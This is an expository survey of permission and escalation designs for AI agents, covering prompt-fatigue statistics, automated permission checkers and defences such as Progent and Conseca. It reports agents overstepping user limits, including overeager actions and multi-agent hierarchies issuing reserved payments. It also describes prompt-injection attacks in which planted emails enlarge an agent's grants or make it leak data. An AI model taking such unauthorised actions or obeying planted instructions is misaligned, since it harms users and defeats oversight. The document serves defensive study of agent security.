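Classifiers that refer uncertain access decisions to a higher authority predate AI agents. Molloy, Dickens and colleagues described one in *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty* (2011). A central server holds the full policy, but contacting it may be slow, expensive or impossible. A local classifier therefore learns from the server's past decisions and predicts whether a new request is legitimate. Another component then decides whether to allow the request, deny it or defer to the server.

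This calculation compares the expected results of the three options, as the earlier invoice calculation did, but it also includes the gain from allowing a legitimate request. With the costs from the earlier choice between paying and explaining, the system should still ask when the probability of a payment is between 0.2 and 0.98.

Molloy and colleagues tested a version of the design that gives extra weight to uncertainty about damage, using a large company's records of permissions for system administrators. It made up to 75% fewer queries than a system that only stored and reused exact answers. When few requests repeated, it also achieved eight times the other system's overall value, but the two performed almost identically when most requests repeated.

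The calculation assumes that the server is always right. That is reasonable when the server holds the official policy, but a person can misread a question or approve it without thinking.

Learning to defer removes this assumption. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. The training data include samples of the expert's decisions. Training penalizes the classifier's mistakes on the cases the system keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on, so the system can learn to keep a difficult case if the expert would do worse. To train a permission system this way, a company would need records of each request, the user's answer and the grant that later proved correct. An ordinary approval log does not record which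 grant proved correct.

Fleming and colleagues propose a rule that has no such learning step. It escalates a request if either its risk or the model's uncertainty passes a limit. The risk of a task is the highest risk score among its tools. To estimate uncertainty, the system can generate a policy with several models, or several times with one model, and measure how much the policies differ. This would reveal the ambiguity in the Henderson message if the policies reflected different readings of it, but not if they all reflected the same guess.

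The paper works through two invented cases and reports no experiment. An agent that counts sales leads and posts the total to a chat channel has a risk of 3 out of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so it proceeds automatically. An agent responding to a security incident has a risk of 9.5, because it has to change a firewall, and an uncertainty of 0.75, so a security analyst reviews the plan.

In this design, both kinds of escalation go to a security officer. The officer can judge whether a firewall change is too risky, but cannot know which task the accountant had in mind. A better design would send questions about the task to the user and high-risk requests to the officer.

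### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. In its "auto mode", a separate model reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts concern routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a description of the whole job, which is closer to a clarifying question.

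Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically allowed some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

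Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone, so a person added almost nothing as a second check in this test.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

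Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment, with none of their own projects at risk, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. People may be more careful with their own files. In a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but asked for more independent confirmation and pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

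Other sources support the general finding about fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear. For example, a prompt to run a short script does not show what the script does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of reviewers' attention, in which every unnecessary question leaves less attention for questions about dangerous actions.

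People did better in the study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The study was short, described each action in plain language and included many excessive actions, all of which may have helped.

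Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. When asked about such actions under their own "ask" rules, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% for those who reviewed everything. For example, the rule-setters let the assistant read private messages in 17 of 23 cases.

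The study cannot explain this difference, partly because the group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back, and because Yan added some participants to the group without random assignment. Even so, an "ask" rule gives no protection by itself, because it only postpones the decision, and the person may then approve an action that a "never" rule would have stopped.

### How good is an automated second checker?

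Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 7% to 28%.

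The checker works in two stages. A quick filter passes most actions and sends suspicious ones to a slower review. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly stopped 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower review almost eliminated the false alarms but increased the misses.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. This matters for ambiguous requests because the checker judges whether an action is dangerous and authorised without first establishing which task the user meant. Paying Henderson, for example, is an ordinary action that is right or wrong depending only on what the user intended.

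Independent tests on ambiguous requests gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts whose general purpose was clear but whose scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the intended scope, partly because it did not review file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Even among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

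Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same prompts with newer versions of three products. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Their block rates for out-of-scope and authorized actions did not differ significantly.

The cause was mostly missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but did not say whose files. Only the user's own files were in scope, but the agent tried to delete a colleague's and the checker approved. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Stronger models did not solve this. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses in Claude Code fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because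 the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as files in the development area that belong to Alex, and submitted the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
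|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold usually cannot do. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. This is the best available evidence for clarifying the task before checking permissions.

This evidence is still indirect, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's correct answers. Those sentences were complete and accurate, which a user's reply might not be. Some samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. They also did not measure how often a system would have to interrupt users to get this information.

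Some errors remained even when the scope was clear. In one run, Codex's checker gave 30 actions a low score for authorization and a medium score for risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked limited or reversible. Low risk should not make up for missing authorization. The either-or rule from Fleming and colleagues is sounder in this respect, because a good score on one test cannot cancel a bad score on the other.

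### Predicting what the user would allow

A system could also ask fewer questions by predicting the answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a study presented at a 2026 security conference, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 203 people whether an assistant should share various kinds of personal data with the tools it used. They then built a predictor that combines a language model, which is given some of the person's past decisions, with a method that finds people who made similar choices.

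The predictor was right 85.1% of the time overall. Its accuracy depended on how much it knew about the person:

| Past requests available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

The first figure is worse than it looks because a system that always allowed sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time (participants allowed it in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data). The predictor becomes useful only once it has some history.

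When it answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of the decisions and left the rest to the user. The data also contained only permanent decisions, marked "always share" or "never share". The test left out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are probably harder to predict.

Accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data. For payment details it was 59.1%, and the predictor refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. Wrongly refusing a request is safer than wrongly allowing one, but refusing this often would make a payment assistant nearly useless.

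Even a perfect predictor of people's choices would reproduce their mistakes. In the study, 90% of participants shared unneeded data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. When they wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Predicting someone's preferences also doesn't settle what they mean by an ambiguous request. An accountant who has approved every past payment to Henderson may only want an explanation this time.

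### When asking stops being worthwhile

The earlier calculation for the Henderson message assumed that a question costs 1 and always gets the right answer. Without asking, the best choice was to grant only read_billing, at an expected cost of 2.5. Now suppose the user picks the wrong task with probability e, perhaps by tapping the wrong button, and is equally likely to pick either of the other two. By the costs used before, a wrong answer costs 28.4 on average, so asking costs

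1 + 28.4 × e

This is below 2.5 only if e is less than about 5.3%, so asking is not worthwhile if the user chooses the wrong task more than about once in 19 times. None of the studies above measured how often users choose the wrong task.

Mistaken payments account for 18 of the 28.4. If the answer is "pay", the system can repeat the payee and amount and ask the user to confirm. If this second question also costs 1 and always catches a mistaken payment, the system can tolerate wrong answers to the first question up to about 11% of the time. This assumes the user reads the confirmation, which the Claude Code data give some reason to doubt.

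Approval prompts are more fragile. The table applies the error rates from the studies to the earlier choice between paying (probability 0.9) and explaining (0.1), with the same costs, charging 1 for asking a person and nothing for an automated check:

| Who decides | Unneeded permissions stopped | Needed permissions refused | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, always grant | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
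| Nobody, always withhold | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| A person who is always right | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| A person like those who approved every action for Yan | 59.6% | 5.9% | 3.3 |
| A person like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | 5.3 |
| The checkers tested by Yang and colleagues, original request | 8–33% | 10–42% | 5.1–5.3 |
| The same checkers, scope stated | 74–92% | 2–3% | 0.5–1.4 |

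Asking a person is better than withholding the permission only if that person catches more than 30% of unneeded permissions. Asking someone who catches 13.6% is worse than granting the permission without asking, because the prompt interrupts them and adds little protection. Their approval raises the probability that the user wants a payment from 0.90 to only 0.91.

These rates come from tests of coding commands and everyday errands, so they are only a rough guide to payments. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers. An automated checker is useful once it has the scope, but it is a poor substitute for finding out what the scope is.

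### When nobody answers

A user may not answer a question because they are asleep, have closed the program or never saw it, so the system should not treat silence as approval. While it waits, it can usually keep the permissions that every reading of the task needs and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user wrote "Sort out the Henderson invoice and send me last month's statement", the agent can send the statement and leave the invoice until the user replies.

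For minor actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would suit saving a draft reply to Henderson but not sending it.

Similarly, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, where there is nobody to ask, it stops. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but unattended runs still started in manual mode.

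Stopping is a sensible default when delay does little harm. When delay would do serious harm, the system has to choose without help. The threshold for granting make_payment without the option to ask is about 0.91, as calculated earlier, rather than 0.98. If the probability that the user wants a payment is 0.95, the system should ask while someone is available, but grant the permission if nobody can answer and the payment cannot wait. A company can still exclude some permissions from this rule, and should do so where a single mistake would be unacceptable.

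### Emergency override and later audit

Sometimes withholding a permission causes more harm than almost any misuse would, as when a hospital's booking system fails at night. Hospitals already let staff override access restrictions in an emergency, which is often called "breaking the glass". A doctor can open a restricted record, and the system logs the access for later review.

The incident case by Fleming and colleagues comes close to emergency override for agents. After the analyst approves the plan once, the system records the agent's actions in detail and issues a token that lasts about ten minutes. But because the analyst approves before the agent acts, this is a fast escalation rather than a true override. Emergency override for AI agents seems to be untested.

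For the hospital's repair agent, administrators could write the emergency grant in advance. It might allow one restart of the booking server and, only if that fails, a restore from backup. The grant would expire within minutes and stay within the agent's ceiling, and its use would alert the staff on call. A monitoring system, not the agent, should declare the emergency, because otherwise the agent could give itself more permissions whenever it got stuck.

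Later audit also deters an agent less than it deters a doctor. A doctor who opens a record without good reason risks losing their job. An agent has no comparable reason to hold back, so the log mainly helps people repair the damage and correct the rules. An emergency grant should therefore favour actions that staff can still reverse when they read the log the next morning.

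## What if the task changes, or an attacker shapes how it is described?

If a system adds permissions whenever the task changes and never removes any, the agent accumulates every permission it has needed, even if each grant was minimal. Replacing the old grant at each change prevents this, but an attacker may then be able to trigger a change. An attacker who adds a plausible task to the list of candidates gains extra permissions under the union rule, can block work under the intersection rule, and can flood the user with questions under the escalation rule. The safest principle is that text from an untrusted source must never enlarge a grant. The drawback is that agents often learn what a legitimate task requires only by reading such text.

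### How minimal grants become a union

Suppose the accountant asks the finance assistant to explain the Henderson invoice. The assistant finds that Henderson has charged twice for one delivery, so the accountant tells it to dispute the charge and, once a corrected invoice arrives, to pay. The system identifies all three tasks correctly and adds exactly what each one needs. After k tasks, the agent holds

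N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₖ)

| Task | Added | Held if nothing lapses | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | read_billing | read_billing | None |
| Dispute | read_contract, send_external_email | read_billing, read_contract, send_external_email | None |
| Pay | make_payment | All four | read_contract, send_external_email |

By the time the agent pays, it holds both make_payment and send_external_email, the combination the company forbids. To prevent this, the system has to check everything the agent would hold after each new permission is added. Checking only the new permission would miss the problem, because make_payment is acceptable on its own. A better classifier would not help either, because every prediction was right.

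*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this accumulation "capability creep" and treats it as a form of attack. Every tool call is authorized, so controls that examine one call at a time cannot detect it. Accumulation also happens without an attacker. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, warns that an agent can hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Agents that start fresh for each task avoid the problem only because their permissions reset.

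A system can get the same benefit by replacing the grant at each change, so that the agent holds only N(tₖ). But it must then decide whose instructions count as a change of task. If a sentence in Henderson's invoice can trigger a change, Henderson can influence the agent's permissions.

### What an attacker gains under each rule

Noyan treats the task classifier as trusted but calls this the strongest assumption in the design. The classifier reads text that an attacker can influence, and it "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". For example, the accountant might forward an email from Henderson with the note "Sort this out". If the classifier reads the whole message, whoever wrote the email can suggest tasks.

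Adding a candidate task can shrink the intersection or enlarge the union, never the reverse. Suppose the email mentions new bank details, and the classifier adds the task "update the supplier's bank details", which needs read_billing and edit_supplier. The union rule would give the agent edit_supplier, which would let it redirect future payments, while the intersection rule would still give it only read_billing. However, a different email could add a task, such as asking Henderson to resend the invoice, that leaves the intersection empty, and the work would stop.

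Under the escalation rule, the system asks about the permissions that are in the union but not in the intersection. Each added task can enlarge that set but never shrink it, so an attacker can generate questions by adding tasks. More questions worsen approval fatigue, and the attacker may need only one wrong approval. If a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests, and each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one of ten is about 65%. A clarifying question can also present the attacker's suggestion as if it were the system's own, as in "Do you want me to explain the invoice, pay it, dispute it or update the bank details?"

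An attacker may also be able to push the other tasks off the list:

| Rule | Attacker adds a task | Attacker's task is the only one left |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | The agent may lose permissions it needs | The agent gets everything the attacker's task needs |
| Union | The agent gains the attacker's permissions | The agent gets everything the attacker's task needs |
| Escalation | The user gets more questions | The agent gets everything the attacker's task needs, without a question |

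These results follow from the definitions, and no published experiment seems to have compared the rules under attack. When an attacker can only add tasks, the intersection rule is the safest of the three for sensitive permissions, because the work it blocks is at least visible. When only the attacker's task remains, all three rules give the same result, because no other task is left to combine or conflict with it. Protecting what the classifier reads therefore matters more than the choice of rule. Conformal guarantees can't replace that protection, because they fail when an attacker makes new requests unlike the old ones.

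### Untrusted text must never enlarge a grant

This principle gives designers a test. Let r be the user's request together with any other information the system trusts, and let x be text from an untrusted source. The grant G should satisfy

G(r, x) ⊆ G(r) for every x

unless an authorized person approves the addition. Developers can look for violations by running the same request with and without outside text and comparing the grants. But they cannot try every possible text, so it is safer to keep x away from the component that sets permissions.

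Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose a system, Conseca, that works this way. A language model writes a policy from the user's request and from context that the developer has marked as trusted. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's actions against that policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send messages only from the user's account to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line, and did not let it delete any emails.

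Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test used one planted email and a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it demonstrates the idea but provides little evidence of how often it would fail.

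The protection depends on what counts as trusted. The prototype trusts email addresses and file names, although outsiders can choose both. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an email address could contain malicious instructions. In the invoice example, the system should trust the accountant's "Sort this out" but not the forwarded email below it, even though both arrive in the same message.

Keeping the grant fixed also doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the permissions in it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Conseca's planner still reads untrusted content. An attacker who controls the planner can propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm. Conseca checks actions one at a time, so it would not detect the pattern. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026),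 Ji, Wu and colleagues criticise several similar systems for the same reason and instead track how information flows between tools and agents.

### Progent: automatic narrowing, approved widening

A policy that never changes cannot adapt to what the agent learns. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model revise the policy during the work but treat the two directions of change differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

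A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. A new policy that removes ten permissions and adds one still counts as an expansion. The system uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to compare the policies, so a persuasive email cannot influence the result. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

In the researchers' example, a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes adding tools to read emails and post to Slack. Adding them requires approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the system automatically restricts messages to that name. One of the recent emails then contains a hidden instruction to forward the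 inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose a new permission, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, so someone can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt injection benchmarks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents did their legitimate tasks about as well as before. In both tests, the system automatically approved every proposed expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the results mainly show that the model rarely proposed harmful ones.

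In another AgentDojo setting, the initial policy stayed fixed and 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Allowing all updates reduced this to 1.0%, and refusing every expansion reduced it slightly further. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

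Automatic approval fails the test for untrusted text, but refusal and careful review both pass. Even with refusal or careful review, Progent starts from a policy based on the user's request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to a policy that allows too much, so Progent still needs a rule for choosing among candidate tasks.

Progent can also enforce a fixed policy across all tasks. Anything this policy explicitly forbids stays forbidden, whatever the task's own policy allows. But if the fixed policy doesn't mention a tool, the task's policy applies, and an attacker might still gain access to the tool through an approved expansion. A company that wants a complete limit on an agent's permissions must therefore explicitly forbid everything outside that limit. The AgentDojo tests used the fixed policy only to allow harmless reading tools, so they did not measure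 how well such a limit works. The other defences are still needed, since an attacker can use anything within the limit.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to let permissions grow and shrink without asking about every expansion. An agent starts with a small baseline and may acquire more within limits its owner sets in advance. Each addition is a lease that expires. In their example, a read permission lasts at most 60 minutes and a write permission at most 20. While a lease lasts, it uses up a budget that refills slowly.

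The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

cost rate = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is a permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the largest share of any forbidden combination that the session already has. With the Rule of Two as the limit, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. Adding the third would make s infinite, so the system refuses it.

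In the worked example, a coding agent has already read untrusted text. Reading a public repository's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write permission introduces a second property, so the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. An agent that reads first, requests write access only when it has a fix, and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it held both for 20 minutes from the start.

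As in their version of the Rule of Two, the session keeps its properties after a lease ends. In another part of the example, a hidden instruction makes the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The owner receives one question about 22 repositories instead of 22 questions. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all eight permissions, but the system still refuses its later attempt to publish because the session has contained private data. The agent cannot avoid this refusal by requesting a new session, because only the owner can start one.

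Elastic least privilege also fails the strict test for untrusted text, because the agent gained eight permissions through the hidden instruction without anyone's approval. The design limits how much authority an attacker can obtain and for how long, and the ceiling blocks the most dangerous combination. But an agent can leak data in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend either forbidding any permission whose misuse would be irreversible or requiring approval each time it is used.

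An attacker could also exhaust the budget to stop legitimate work, much as an attacker can empty the intersection. When the system asks the owner a question, an agent under an attacker's influence could give a misleading reason for its request. Parkinson and colleagues therefore suggest building each explanation from facts that the permission system already holds, such as the original task and the permissions requested.

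Permissions can still accumulate, though more slowly. If an agent repeatedly needs the same permission, the system proposes adding it to the baseline. Many individually reasonable additions can eventually make the baseline too broad, so owners have to review it as a whole.

This proposal has not been evaluated. The figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and nobody has shown that agents would respond sensibly to the prices. The limits work whether or not the agent cooperates, but only if every route to a resource passes through the permission system.

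### How a chain of agents loses the user's limits

A task's description can change without an attacker when one agent passes it to another. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved. For example, the agents must check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payment before the user approves it. The agents have the tools for both, and no text in the environment encourages them to overstep.

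The researchers compared single agents, networks of equal agents and hierarchies in which supervisors delegate to workers. Without any defence, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, networks in 0.7% and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of the tasks, compared with 86.1% for networks. The hierarchies' rate of unauthorized actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. In more than 70% of the cases where the user's restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff, when the leading agent restated the task.

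A capable leader was not enough to prevent unauthorized actions. They occurred in 24.9% of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol led workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, compared with 1.0% when Sol filled every position in the hierarchies. Sol often lost the restriction in both cases, but as a worker it usually refrained from the reserved action anyway.

Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. Their runs, with and without a defence, totalled 90,000. The first defence writes a policy from the user's original request and checks every tool call against it. The second passes the policy from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow but never widen it.

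| Defence | Effect on unauthorized actions | Needed calls blocked, worst case | Fall in completion, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the original request | Reduced for every combination of models | 3.5% | 4.5 points |
| Pass on a narrowing policy | Eliminated | 54.5% | 36.3 points |

Both defences keep later messages from enlarging the grant, but the narrowing policy makes the agents much less useful. Each delegating agent has to guess what the agents below it will need, and because the policy intersects these guesses, no later agent can restore a permission that an earlier one removed. Macaroons can also only narrow permissions, but in the invoice example their limits come from a billing record, which is a much better basis than an agent's guess.

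The check against the original request gives each tool a permitted scope and a stage (allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed). A call within the scope of a tool that is allowed now goes ahead, and a call clearly outside the scope fails. If the checker cannot decide or breaks down, the system treats the scope as uncertain and asks for confirmation. If a breakdown counted as permission, an attacker could gain access by making the checker fail. Asking for confirmation still lets an attacker generate questions, but this is less dangerous if the system limits or groups them.

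The main results assume that the user approves every confirmation, and the researchers count a request for confirmation as a successful interception. The results therefore measure how well the system recognises when to ask, but not whether people would answer correctly. The experiment contains no attackers, so it does not test how hostile text affects these chains.

### When legitimate tasks emerge from untrusted text

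Refusing to let outside text expand an agent's permissions can block useful work. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks an agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Conseca cannot determine which permissions this task needs without reading the email, and reading it would let the email's contents influence the policy. Alice's to-do list poses the same problem for Progent. The legitimate instructions and the attack both arrive in emails, so their source does not distinguish them.

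Common benchmarks understate this burden. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan in response to what it reads. A policy based on the initial request can therefore cover most of them, which helps explain why Progent's fixed policy worked so well there. For the same reason, the finding that 6% of updates needed approval may not hold for more open-ended work.

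AgentDyn contains 60 tasks that all require new planning along the way. They take an average of 7.1 steps, and the agent has about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Each task includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks. Progent's performance also dropped sharply, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for so many tools. Some filters meant to remove malicious instructions also removed the helpful ones, and agents using those filters completed almost no tasks. Almost all of the ten defences either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

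A system can still do some of this work by treating outside text as proposals. After reading the manager's email, it could show the user the tasks it found, who requested them and which permissions each needs, then grant only what the user approves. For Henderson's email, it could say, "The sender asks us to change the bank details. Do you want to do this?" This would make clear that the request came from the sender, but the accountant would still have to confirm the new details with Henderson through another channel, because a real supplier and an impostor could send the same email.
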